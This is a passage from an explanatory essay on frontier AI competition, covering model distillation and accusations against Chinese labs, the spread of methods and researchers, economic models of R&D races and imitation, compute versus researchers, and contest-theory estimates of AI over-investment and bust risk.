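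In the original version of the technique, the student learns from more than the finished answers. Before each token, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 5%. If the teacher's probability for token $w$ is $p(w)$ and the student's is $q(w)$, training adjusts the student to reduce

$$-\sum_w p(w)\,\log q(w)$$

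which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student learns that Canberra is right and also that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Tuesday.

A rival that sees only the teacher's text does not know $p(w)$, so it can only reduce $-\log q(w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the token the teacher actually wrote. Over many answers, the average of this quantity comes close to the quantity above, because the teacher writes each token about as often as its probability implies. Text alone is therefore enough, but the rival needs more of it. Most of the current dispute concerns this text-only version, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that calling it distillation is somewhat inaccurate.

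### What a student learns

DeepSeek's experiments give some of the clearest public evidence. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to teach several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. Epoch AI collected the scores below for AIME (a hard school mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four possible answers). Size means the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

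| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion student is about a fifth of its teacher's size and scores only 4.5 points lower on MATH, but more than 20 points lower on each of the other tests. The smallest student gets a third of the science questions right, when guessing would get a quarter. On MATH, distillation seems to save almost all the compute otherwise needed to reach the same score. The saving on the science questions is several-fold. Epoch AI guesses that it is also several-fold for a broad set of abilities, but calls its evidence "shoddy". Small models are especially weak at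 recalling facts, probably because they have fewer parameters to store them in.

Distillation also leaves the follower with most of its other costs. It needs its own base model or someone else's open weights. To make the student reason well on many kinds of task, it usually has to add training by trial and error, using its own exercises and chips. It also has to find out what works, and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as those two labs combined. Epoch AI thinks distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

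Rivals also cannot start distilling a model until they have access to it. A lab can delay distillation for as long as it likes by keeping its strongest model for internal use or selling it only to selected customers, but it gives up sales.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and it alleged at least 10 million exchanges in MiniMax's case. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suggested that an exchange might run to 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI used that figure to calculate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times the 4 billion DeepSeek used to train its student models. Lambert's figure is a guess, but even at 1,000 tokens per exchange MiniMax would have collected 10 billion, still more than DeepSeek used.

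Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models, as @IT reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open models. Google and OpenAI signed it a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Many of the signatories use open models or sell chips for them, and the letter is little evidence of what Moonshot did.

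Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Outsiders can't check the count of exchanges because Anthropic and the companies it accuses hold the records. Even an accurate count would not show how much the exchanges improved the models.

Some people have looked for independent evidence of copying by comparing the words and phrases that each model overuses. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust the method and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on text from DeepSeek's. The web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so a model could pick up another's habits without anyone planning it.

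The labs argue that distillation breaches their terms of service. They avoid copyright claims because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights.

### Published methods and open weights

A follower can learn a good deal from what other labs publish, and sometimes it only needs to know that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, but did not publish the method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. Several other labs produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute.

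Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek released its model weights, and more companies entered. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), says that some Chinese labs "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek", and that many needed only about six months to get close to the best open-weight models. The Chinese search company Baidu, which had kept its models closed, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

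The first four months of that sequence probably understate how long the method took to spread to DeepSeek, because OpenAI must have finished most of its work some time before the announcement. Epoch AI also reports, as hearsay, that Anthropic had reasoning models working about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must have done most of the work before OpenAI announced its own.

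In biology, a small academic team closed much of the gap with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while knowing only the outline of its design. The team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and published it in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's own paper. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

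Publishing methods helps the leaders as well. DeepSeek has described a way to cut the memory a model needs while it runs, and a way to train by trial and error that uses less compute. A lab with ten times DeepSeek's compute can use both. When leader and follower both adopt a method, the follower is no closer than before.

Some labs have become less willing to publish weights. Meta released Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, released Llama 3.1's 96 days after announcing it, and kept its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to K2, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed while releasing smaller ones. The open-weight lag therefore depends partly on which companies choose to publish. If Alibaba caught up with the frontier but kept that model closed, the measured lag would not change.

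### Researchers who change jobs

California's rules let engineers leave one lab and immediately join another, and xAI's failed suit against OpenAI showed how little the old employer can do about it. Their knowledge of failed experiments may be as useful as the successful recipe, since it saves the new employer from repeating them.

Higher pay draws researchers to the labs that are already ahead. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, and junior researchers at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some people move the other way, for example from OpenAI to the French lab Mistral AI, but a leader that can outbid everybody gains more knowledge from job changes than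 a follower does.

Meta tried to return to the frontier by hiring heavily for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In early April 2026, Epoch AI still thought it was unclear whether this would work. A day later Meta released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on the Epoch index, about what Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months before. That is a quick recovery by the standards of the open-weight labs, but Meta also owned hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so hiring alone doesn't explain it.

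Economists have tried to measure the total benefit firms get from one another's research. In one estimate that Epoch AI cites, a firm's market value rises by 2 or 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That is a large gain for a firm that spent nothing extra, but far too small to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

### Copying or independent discovery

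The leading closed labs overtake one another too quickly for copying to explain it. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI took the top score from Google in December 2025, 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google regained it in February 2026, and OpenAI took it back two weeks later. Each time the margin was about a point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores. No lab could have studied a rival's model and trained a better one in two weeks, so the labs must have been developing these models at the same time.

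The same reasoning applies, less firmly, to the fastest open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. If a new training run takes about three months, Epoch AI's rough figure, Moonshot began training K3.1 Pro before Fable 5.1 went on sale. Moonshot could still have used answers from older Claude models, or from Fable 5.1 in the last stages of training, but it could not have copied the whole model.

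Z.ai's record also suggests substantial independent work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces the lab's models back to March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and gives a simplest explanation for the lab's success, which is that the people there are "very good at what they do". This experience does not rule out distillation, since a skilled lab would also get more out of a teacher model's answers.

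*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) compares the pattern to a rubber band, in which open models close the gap to the frontier within months each time the leaders pull ahead. Späth expects the pattern's future to depend on the contest between firms protecting their models and rivals trying to replicate them more cheaply. But secrecy and terms of service, unlike a patent, do not stop followers who catch up through their own research.

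In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, which might have tested how much copying matters. But in the same few months the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware suggested in November that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to nine, though Raschka's count in early December still had the leading Chinese model about three months behind. If the lag does lengthen, it will be hard to say whether the defences or the chip rules were responsible.

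## Does fast copying weaken the incentive to race?

A lab that expects rivals to match its next model within a few months has less to gain from building it than a firm that expects a twenty-year patent. Suppose a lead brings a lab an extra $1 billion of profit a month, and the lab discounts future money at 1% a month. Neither number comes from a real lab. The value today of a lead lasting *n* months, in billions of dollars, is

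$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1.01^{t}}=\frac{1-1.01^{-n}}{0.01}$$

This comes to about $91 billion over the 240 months of a patent, but only about $3.9 billion over a four-month lead and $11 billion over a one-year lead.

Firms in a patent race do less research when the prize is smaller. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives an example in which two firms compete for a winner-take-all prize and the first success takes three years on average. If the prize shrinks from 91 to 3.9 and a given amount of research costs the same as before, the average wait grows to 54 years and each firm spends about 330 times less per year. The size of the fall depends on the example's cost function, in which doubling the effort quadruples the cost, so only the direction is informative.

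Yet labs spend more each year. Either the calculation leaves out something important or the labs are making a very expensive mistake.

### When a firm would rather wait

Copying shrinks the winner's prize, but it also gives the loser something. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, study two firms, either of which could develop an innovation that may then spread to the other. Each firm has two incentives to develop it. The stand-alone incentive is how much better off the firm is than if neither firm innovated, and the preemption incentive is how much better off it is than if its rival innovated.

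Suppose a firm earns $10 million a month. It would earn $14 million if it alone had the innovation and $6 million if only its rival had it. Its stand-alone incentive is $4 million a month and its preemption incentive is $8 million. If copying were free and immediate, the firm would earn $12 million whoever did the research. Its stand-alone incentive would fall to $2 million and its preemption incentive to zero, so it would still want the innovation to exist but would prefer its rival to pay for it.

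Katz and Shapiro find that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. If a new generation of frontier models counts as a major innovation and is easy to imitate, their result implies that the leading labs would hold back from developing it, but those labs continue to develop new generations.

Doraszelski works out when a race becomes a waiting game. When a rival succeeds, a firm that is still racing loses its expected profit from continuing and receives whatever a copier can earn. If copying is more profitable than continuing to race, the firm gains from its rival's success. It then reduces its own effort when its rival works harder, whereas in an ordinary race it would increase it.

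In the table, the winner's payoff stays fixed while the loser's rises. Doraszelski calculated the top and bottom rows, and the others follow from the same formulas.

| Loser's payoff, as a share of the winner's | Each firm's hazard rate when it acts alone | Expected wait (years) | Hazard rate that is best for both firms together | Expected wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 3.0 | 0.085 | 5.9 |
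| 25% | 0.138 | 3.6 | 0.098 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 0.112 | 4.5 | 0.109 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 0.090 | 5.5 | 0.119 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 0.073 | 6.9 | 0.129 | 3.9 |

The firms do more research than is best for them jointly if the loser gets less than about 52% of what the winner gets, and too little if the loser gets more.

Copying makes waiting attractive only if copiers make money, so where AI falls in this table depends on what happens to prices after a rival catches up. If both labs go on earning $1 billion a month indefinitely, the winner earns $100 billion in total and the loser $96 billion, and both should wait. If competition instead drives profits to zero once the rival catches up, the winner earns $3.9 billion and the loser nothing, so the labs should race, though for a small prize.

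Other models also suggest that AI labs should wait, because frontier AI has costly research and fast-growing demand. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) describes a model in which a product gets better the longer a firm spends developing it. Firms race to be first if development mainly takes time, but if it mainly takes expensive research, the firm that enters later does better and the first launch comes later. In *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019), firms wait when demand is growing quickly and unpredictably.

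Labs that release comparable models close together may still have delayed investing. In a model by the economists Femminis and Martini, where the first firm's investment lowers the second firm's costs, the leader delays investing until the follower is ready to invest as soon as it benefits from the lower costs. The gap between their investments is short even though the leader has waited. The interval between two releases is therefore weak evidence about how hard the labs were racing beforehand.

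### Why copying takes research

So far the loser has copied without effort. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argue that firms do research partly in order to learn from others. In their model, a firm's new knowledge is

$$z_i = M_i+\gamma_i\Big(\theta\sum_{j\neq i}M_j+T\Big)$$

where $M_i$ is the firm's own research, $\theta$ is the share of its rivals' research that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university work. The fraction $\gamma_i$ is how much of this outside knowledge the firm can use, and it rises with the firm's own research. A firm that does no research can learn little, however much leaks.

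More leakage has two opposite effects on how much research a firm does. The firm's discoveries help its rivals more, which is a reason to do less research. But the firm also has more to learn from its rivals, which is a reason to do more. Cohen and Levinthal show that the second effect can be larger, so an industry whose secrets leak may spend more on research than one whose secrets are safe.

Their follow-up article, *Absorptive Capacity*, tests this on American business data and finds that leakage has a positive effect on research in two groups of industries. They caution that this is not a direct test of the model.

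Cohen and Levinthal's argument fits Chinese labs such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which devote much of their compute to experiments. But a lab's own research helps it learn from rivals most when learning is hard. If a lab could get most of a rival's abilities by training on the answers of the rival's model, it would need little research of its own, and copying would again discourage research, as the ordinary argument holds. Cohen and Levinthal's argument also explains the spending of followers better than that of leaders, who have less to learn from others. However, the closed labs overtake one another so often that each is sometimes a follower.

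### Leads that labs must win again

A lab that loses its lead can win another, which the opening calculation leaves out. Copying makes each race less valuable, but it also means there are many more races. Sixty four-month leads in a row cover the twenty years of a patent, and together they are worth the same $91 billion. A firm would pay up to $91 billion once for the patent, or up to $3.9 billion every four months for the leads, which is nearly $12 billion a year for as long as it wants to stay ahead.

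Fast copying also reduces what a lab earns if it doesn't invest. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests and its profit if it doesn't. A firm with a secure monopoly gains little from a better product that mostly replaces its own sales, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a new model would earn $1.2 billion a month. Over four months, it would add about $0.8 billion to the profit of a lab with a secure lead that already earns $1 billion a month. It would add $4.7 billion to the profit of a lab that has just lost its lead and would otherwise earn about $0.1 billion over the same period. The secure lab would keep its gain for longer, but the other lab has a more urgent reason to spend.

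This is the best argument that copying makes labs race harder. Grossman and Shapiro's model supports it, because both firms in the model speed up when the follower catches up, and copying is one way to catch up.

The argument is weaker than it looks because no lab wins all sixty races. If four equally good labs each led a quarter of the time, each one's leads would be worth about $23 billion. Gilbert notes that when inventors cannot keep others out, more rivals usually mean less profit for each, so competition can reduce research. Repeated leads also explain why labs keep spending, but not why they spend more every year. That would require leads to become more valuable or more expensive to win.

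### Five explanations for the spending

Buyers may pay a high premium for the newest model. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model customers who differ in how much they value quality. In one of their examples, the leader's model has quality 1 and price 0.6, and the copier's has quality 0.5 and price 0.15. If customers' valuations of a unit of quality are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 40% of them buy from the leader before the copier arrives. Afterwards, 10% buy from the leader and 60% from the copier.

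If the leader keeps its price the same, it loses three-quarters of its sales. It can win those customers back with a smaller model of its own at the copier's quality and price, but then it earns only about 63% of its original revenue. A better small model would recover more of the lost revenue, but not all of it. Customers are better off by more than half. The example starts with the leader's model already built, so it doesn't show whether a lab that foresaw the copying would have built it.

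Some buyers evidently pay a premium, since open models have a much smaller share of AI revenue than of AI use. But for the premium alone to make up for the lead lasting only four months, it would have to bring in about 23 times as much profit per month as the patent holder earns.

A brief lead could also win customers who stay. If profit fell by 5% a month after rivals caught up, instead of disappearing at once, the four-month lead would be worth $19 billion, about five times as much. It would therefore be especially useful to measure how many customers AI labs keep when a rival catches up. Evidence from older industries is discouraging for pioneers. Hoppe cites a study of 50 markets by Golder and Tellis, who, unlike earlier researchers, included pioneers that failed. Almost half of the pioneers did not survive, and late entrants did better on average.

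Rivals may be able to copy a result but not the capacity to serve it. In Sen and colleagues' model, a copier pays for the text it trains on and can then supply any number of customers. A real copier needs chips for every answer, so a small lab could match the leader and still have to turn customers away. This protects the leader much better from Moonshot than from Google, which has far more chips. Some of the rise in spending is therefore the cost of serving more customers and isn't puzzling.

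The copy may also be worse than its test scores imply because, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026), a student learns the teacher's answers but not how the teacher recovers from mistakes. On a long task, a small error puts the student in a situation that its examples did not cover, and it makes further errors. If so, the leader's advantage on long tasks lasts longer than the benchmark lag, although even a lead three times as long is worth only $11 billion in the opening calculation.

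Labs may spend now to be in position for a later lead that they expect to be permanent. A one-in-ten chance of such a lead, starting in five years and worth $1 billion a month, is worth about $5.5 billion today, which is more than the four-month lead is worth. A lab with this belief would accept losses on every model until then. But almost any level of spending is reasonable if the expected prize is large enough, so this explanation needs evidence of what labs believe, separate from what they spend.

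Finally, the spending may be a mistake, meaning that a lab would do better by spending less whatever the others did. In patent race models, by contrast, overspending is wasteful only for the firms as a group. Such mistakes are easy to make when nobody knows what a lead is worth, and the labs that overestimate it most will tend to spend the most.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
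|---|---|---|
| Premium for the newest model | A model's price or sales fall sharply when a rival matches it | Customers pay nearly as much for older models |
| Lasting customers | Customers stay, at similar prices, after a rival draws level | Customers move with each release |
| Capacity to serve | Matched labs keep their customers only while chips are scarce | Small rivals rent enough chips to take them |
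| Later permanent lead | Internal plans that accept losses for years in return for a final advantage | Labs cut research when sales disappoint |
| Mistake | Labs that led for long periods still fail to recover their costs | Leaders earn a normal return on what they spent |

The labs hold the revenue and usage records that would settle much of this, but outsiders could still learn something when copying becomes harder for one lab and not for others. If copying weakens the incentive to race, a lab with better defences against distillation should invest more than before. If copying instead pushes labs to race, that lab should feel able to slow its releases. Comparing it with labs whose defences had not changed would help separate this effect from general growth in demand.

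## Do firms race with research effort or with compute?

In the patent race formula, a firm's spending pays only for research. AI companies spend their largest sums on chips and data centres, which also serve customers and which they can rent out or sell if the race goes badly.

### Where the money goes

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Most of it went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. The four companies may spend about $740 billion in 2026, nearly twice the $380 billion that Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025) reported for 2025. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion, according to LaC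 News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend $1,163 billion in 2027.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that fewer than six firms, over two years, accounted for the technology sector's surge in capital spending.

Labs also make spending commitments that run for years. By November 2025 OpenAI had announced infrastructure deals worth about $1 trillion with Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and others. By July 2026 Meta had committed to almost $700 billion of future spending, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

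These totals overstate how much the labs commit to the race, because much of the equipment serves other customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting research, training and serving customers together. The world's AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so OpenAI's share would be two to three million.

Within a lab, compute also costs more than people. The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries, $1 billion on research compute, and three times that on training compute. It therefore spent about $4 billion on compute to develop models, nearly six times the salary bill. But salaries exclude the shares that labs give their staff. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that salary is 40% of total pay. If that holds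 for OpenAI, its staff cost $1.75 billion and compute cost a little over twice as much.

### Can researchers replace compute?

A lab with fewer chips than its rivals might make up for it with more researchers, who could design better experiments and waste less compute. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how strongly labs shift from researchers to compute when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab can replace one with the other fairly easily. If $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole effort.

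Whitfill and Wu combine research compute $K$ and researchers $L$ into one quantity of research effort:

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. They estimate $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs used much more of it per employee. This gives a $\sigma$ of 2.58, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

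But a lab may need to test its ideas on models close to the size of its best one, and its best models kept growing. If compute is measured by the number of these near-frontier experiments a lab can afford, it became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of $\sigma$ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

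The table applies this to a lab with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute, when both train models of the same size. The last two columns come from the formula with an invented $\gamma$ of 0.5.

| Estimate of $\sigma$ | How Whitfill and Wu obtained it | Research effort compared with the rival's | Researchers needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Raw compute | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
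| 0.89 | Raw compute, with its price calculated differently | 29% | 24 times as many |
| About 0 | Near-frontier experiments | 10% | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. The second row is hard to reconcile with that description, because its estimate of 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

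The third estimate has a more serious weakness. Nobody outside the labs knows how much compute each one spent on research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of training compute, based on the single report about OpenAI. They then use training compute to help explain research compute per employee, but training compute is just their research compute series multiplied by three. Only headcount is left to explain, so the close fit means little. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time. The ratio also varies between labs, since experiments at MiniMax and Zhipu AI used much more compute than final training runs.

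More recent work mostly assumes that compute matters and doesn't test whether researchers could replace it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has grown exponentially since 2019 along with compute. They assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and derive that task length and compute must grow at proportional rates. A slowdown in compute would then slow progress by the same proportion, but the model doesn't include the possibility that a lab could compensate by hiring more researchers.

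People at the labs tend to say they are short of compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If speed rises as a constant power of compute, doubling compute would make research about 60% faster. This is one person's guess, and a researcher who doesn't pay for the chips has little reason to underestimate their value.

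The evidence is too limited to choose a value of $\sigma$, but compute will probably become harder to replace as AI systems do more of the research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the copies of an AI researcher that a lab can run count as labour, and running them takes compute. A lab short of chips would then be short of both labour and compute.

### How compute changes the race

In Loury's model, a rival's spending hurts a firm only by raising the chance that the rival wins first. When labs buy chips and electricity from the same suppliers, one lab's order can also raise prices or delay delivery for the others. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes growing bottlenecks in electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment, and warns that firms may over-invest as they sign long contracts to secure future capacity.

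Spending on data centres resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model, because a lab commits the money before it knows how good its models will be or what rivals will have. But NDTV Profit reports that data centre companies have said they may slow their spending if needed.

In a patent race model, the loser loses only what it spent. A company that borrows can also go bankrupt, and its lenders then share the loss. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes a shift in AI investment from companies' own cash flow to debt. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta both spent more cash than they brought in, Meta for the first time since it went public in 2012. Microsoft still brought in $18.6 billion more than it spent.

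Compute also keeps some value when a project fails. The chips that trained an unsuccessful model can train another, serve customers or be rented to another company, whereas research on a method that doesn't work is worth little. A lab's spending on compute is therefore partly a bet on winning the race and partly an ordinary investment in capacity, and no published account separates the two.

### The Tullock contest

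Economists have a model for rivals who spend money to win a prize whose value they can't increase. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the standard version to study lobbying. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, so firm $i$ expects

$$\frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\,V-x_i$$

The same formula applies if each firm gets a share of the market in proportion to its spending, rather than one firm winning outright. A contest can therefore describe several labs selling good models at once, which a patent race can't.

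To find what each firm spends, write $S$ for the total. One more dollar raises firm $i$'s share by $(S-x_i)/S^2$, so the firm keeps spending until $V(S-x_i)/S^2=1$. If there are $n$ equal firms, $S=nx$, and each spends

$$x=\frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}$$

Four firms contesting a $1 trillion prize would spend $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion together, leaving each a profit of $62.5 billion. Two firms would spend $500 billion together, and ten would spend $900 billion. The four-firm total is close to the $740 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet may spend in 2026, but this is a coincidence, because the $1 trillion is an invented round number and much of the companies' equipment isn't for the race.

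Loury's patent race formula becomes Tullock's contest formula if the discount rate is zero and hazard rates are proportional to spending. But Loury's firms bring the invention forward by spending more, which benefits everyone a little. In the basic Tullock contest, extra spending only shifts the chance of winning from one firm to another, so if all four firms spent a tenth as much, each would have the same chance as before.

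Firms also spend more when spending affects the result more strongly. A common extension replaces $x_i$ in the shares with $x_i^R$, which multiplies each firm's spending by $R$. At $R=0.5$, the four firms together spend $375 billion. At $R=4/3$, they spend the whole trillion and expect no profit. An $R$ for frontier AI would have to combine how much added compute improves a model, which researchers have measured as scaling laws, with how many customers a better model attracts.

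A lab that pays less for compute has an advantage in this model. Suppose two labs compete for the trillion-dollar prize and one pays twice as much per chip as the other. Each spends about $222 billion, but the lab with cheaper chips gets twice as many and expects two-thirds of the prize. Google, which designs its own chips, may have this advantage over labs that rent Nvidia's.

### If the biggest spender always wins

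An all-pay auction is a harsher contest in which the firm that spends the most is certain to win and the others lose their money. Each firm has to keep its spending unpredictable, because a rival who knew the amount would spend a dollar more. If the firms are equal, their total spending averages the full value of the prize. Four equal labs contesting $1 trillion would spend an average of $250 billion each and expect zero profit, though they could spend much more or less in any one contest.

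Frontier AI looks closer to a Tullock contest than to an all-pay auction. OpenAI and Google keep overtaking each other by small margins, and neither has driven the other out of the market. An all-pay auction would fit better if all buyers moved to the best model with each release, or if a small lead let one lab pull away permanently.

### Why a larger market may not bring more labs

Both contests take the number of firms as given. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some markets keep only a few large firms no matter how big the market grows. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back. In some industries it is roughly fixed, like the cost of building one efficient factory. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their product more attractive to every customer.

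In a simple version, customers spend $S$ in total and each of $n$ equal firms earns $S/n^2$ before its sunk costs. If entry costs a fixed $62.5 billion, a $1 trillion market has room for four firms and a $4 trillion market for eight. Now let firms choose their quality, and suppose that raising it by 1% raises the sunk cost by $\beta$%. New firms keep entering until nobody makes a profit, and the number of firms then satisfies

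$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n}=\frac{\beta}{2}$$

The formula does not include the size of the market, so if $\beta$ is 4.5, there are four firms in a market of any size. When the market grows from $1 trillion to $4 trillion, each firm's sunk cost rises from $62.5 billion to $250 billion.

This theory offers a reason for labs to spend more every year, which repeated short leads alone don't provide. If demand for AI is growing, a better model is worth more because the lab can sell it to more customers. The theory would also explain why so few companies account for the spending, although four examples of large companies spending heavily can't confirm it.

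Two features of AI weaken the argument. A follower that gets most of the leader's quality through distillation doesn't need to match the leader's spending, so more firms can stay in the market. And spending on compute isn't wholly sunk if a lab can rent out its data centres when it leaves the race.

### The BIS estimate of over-investment

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper from July, applies contest theory to AI spending. Firms in the model compete over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the leader earns most of the revenue. They invest too much for the same reason as the firms in Loury's model. Rungcharoenkitkul adds debt, hardware that is hard to sell outside the industry, and companies that own stakes in one another.

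Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the model's baseline, which Rungcharoenkitkul describes as conservative, total investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level. It rises to about three times the efficient level when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases. New capacity then adds little to the industry's revenue, and most of what a firm gains comes from its rivals.

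Applied to the $740 billion for 2026, a ratio of 1.5 would put the efficient level at about $490 billion, and a ratio of three would put it at about $250 billion. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the model covers the whole build-out and not one year of four companies' spending. Although the model uses real accounts, the ratios are its outputs, and no one can check them because the efficient level can't be observed.

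The BIS annual report uses the same contest model to compare two scenarios for investment between 2025 and 2030, one in which AI earns all the projected revenue and one in which its productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The more competition pushes up spending, the smaller the industry's total surplus, which could become a loss in bad scenarios.

### How the boom could turn into a bust

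The simplest way for the boom to end is for revenue to fall short of expectations. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, only a strong gain in productivity can sustain the boom, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust.

Debt makes the fall worse. Suppose a company owes $60 billion and owns AI hardware that would normally sell for $80 billion. If several companies have to sell at once and the price halves, the hardware brings in only $40 billion, too little to repay the company's lenders. AI hardware is especially exposed to such fire sales because the companies most likely to want it are in trouble at the same time. Firms that invest early to get a head start make a bust more likely because they take on obligations before they know how much customers will pay.

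The losses can also spread through circular financing. A chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in a lab, and the lab promises to buy its chips or computing power for several years. The supplier's future revenue depends partly on its own investment, and if the lab fails, the supplier loses both the stake and the customer. Rungcharoenkitkul's network analysis finds that one firm's trouble can spread through these links, especially if a few companies hold most of them. The BIS adds that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly, and that several lenders may hold claims on the same asset.

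*The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Zhang Tao, the BIS's Asia-Pacific representative, who thinks a correction could unwind "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" because so much of the money comes from hedge funds and private lenders. The BIS also compares AI with canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, the 1920s boom and the dotcom boom, all of which ended in recession. People remember these booms because they ended badly, so they can't show how often large investment in a new technology turns out well.

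### What would weaken the result

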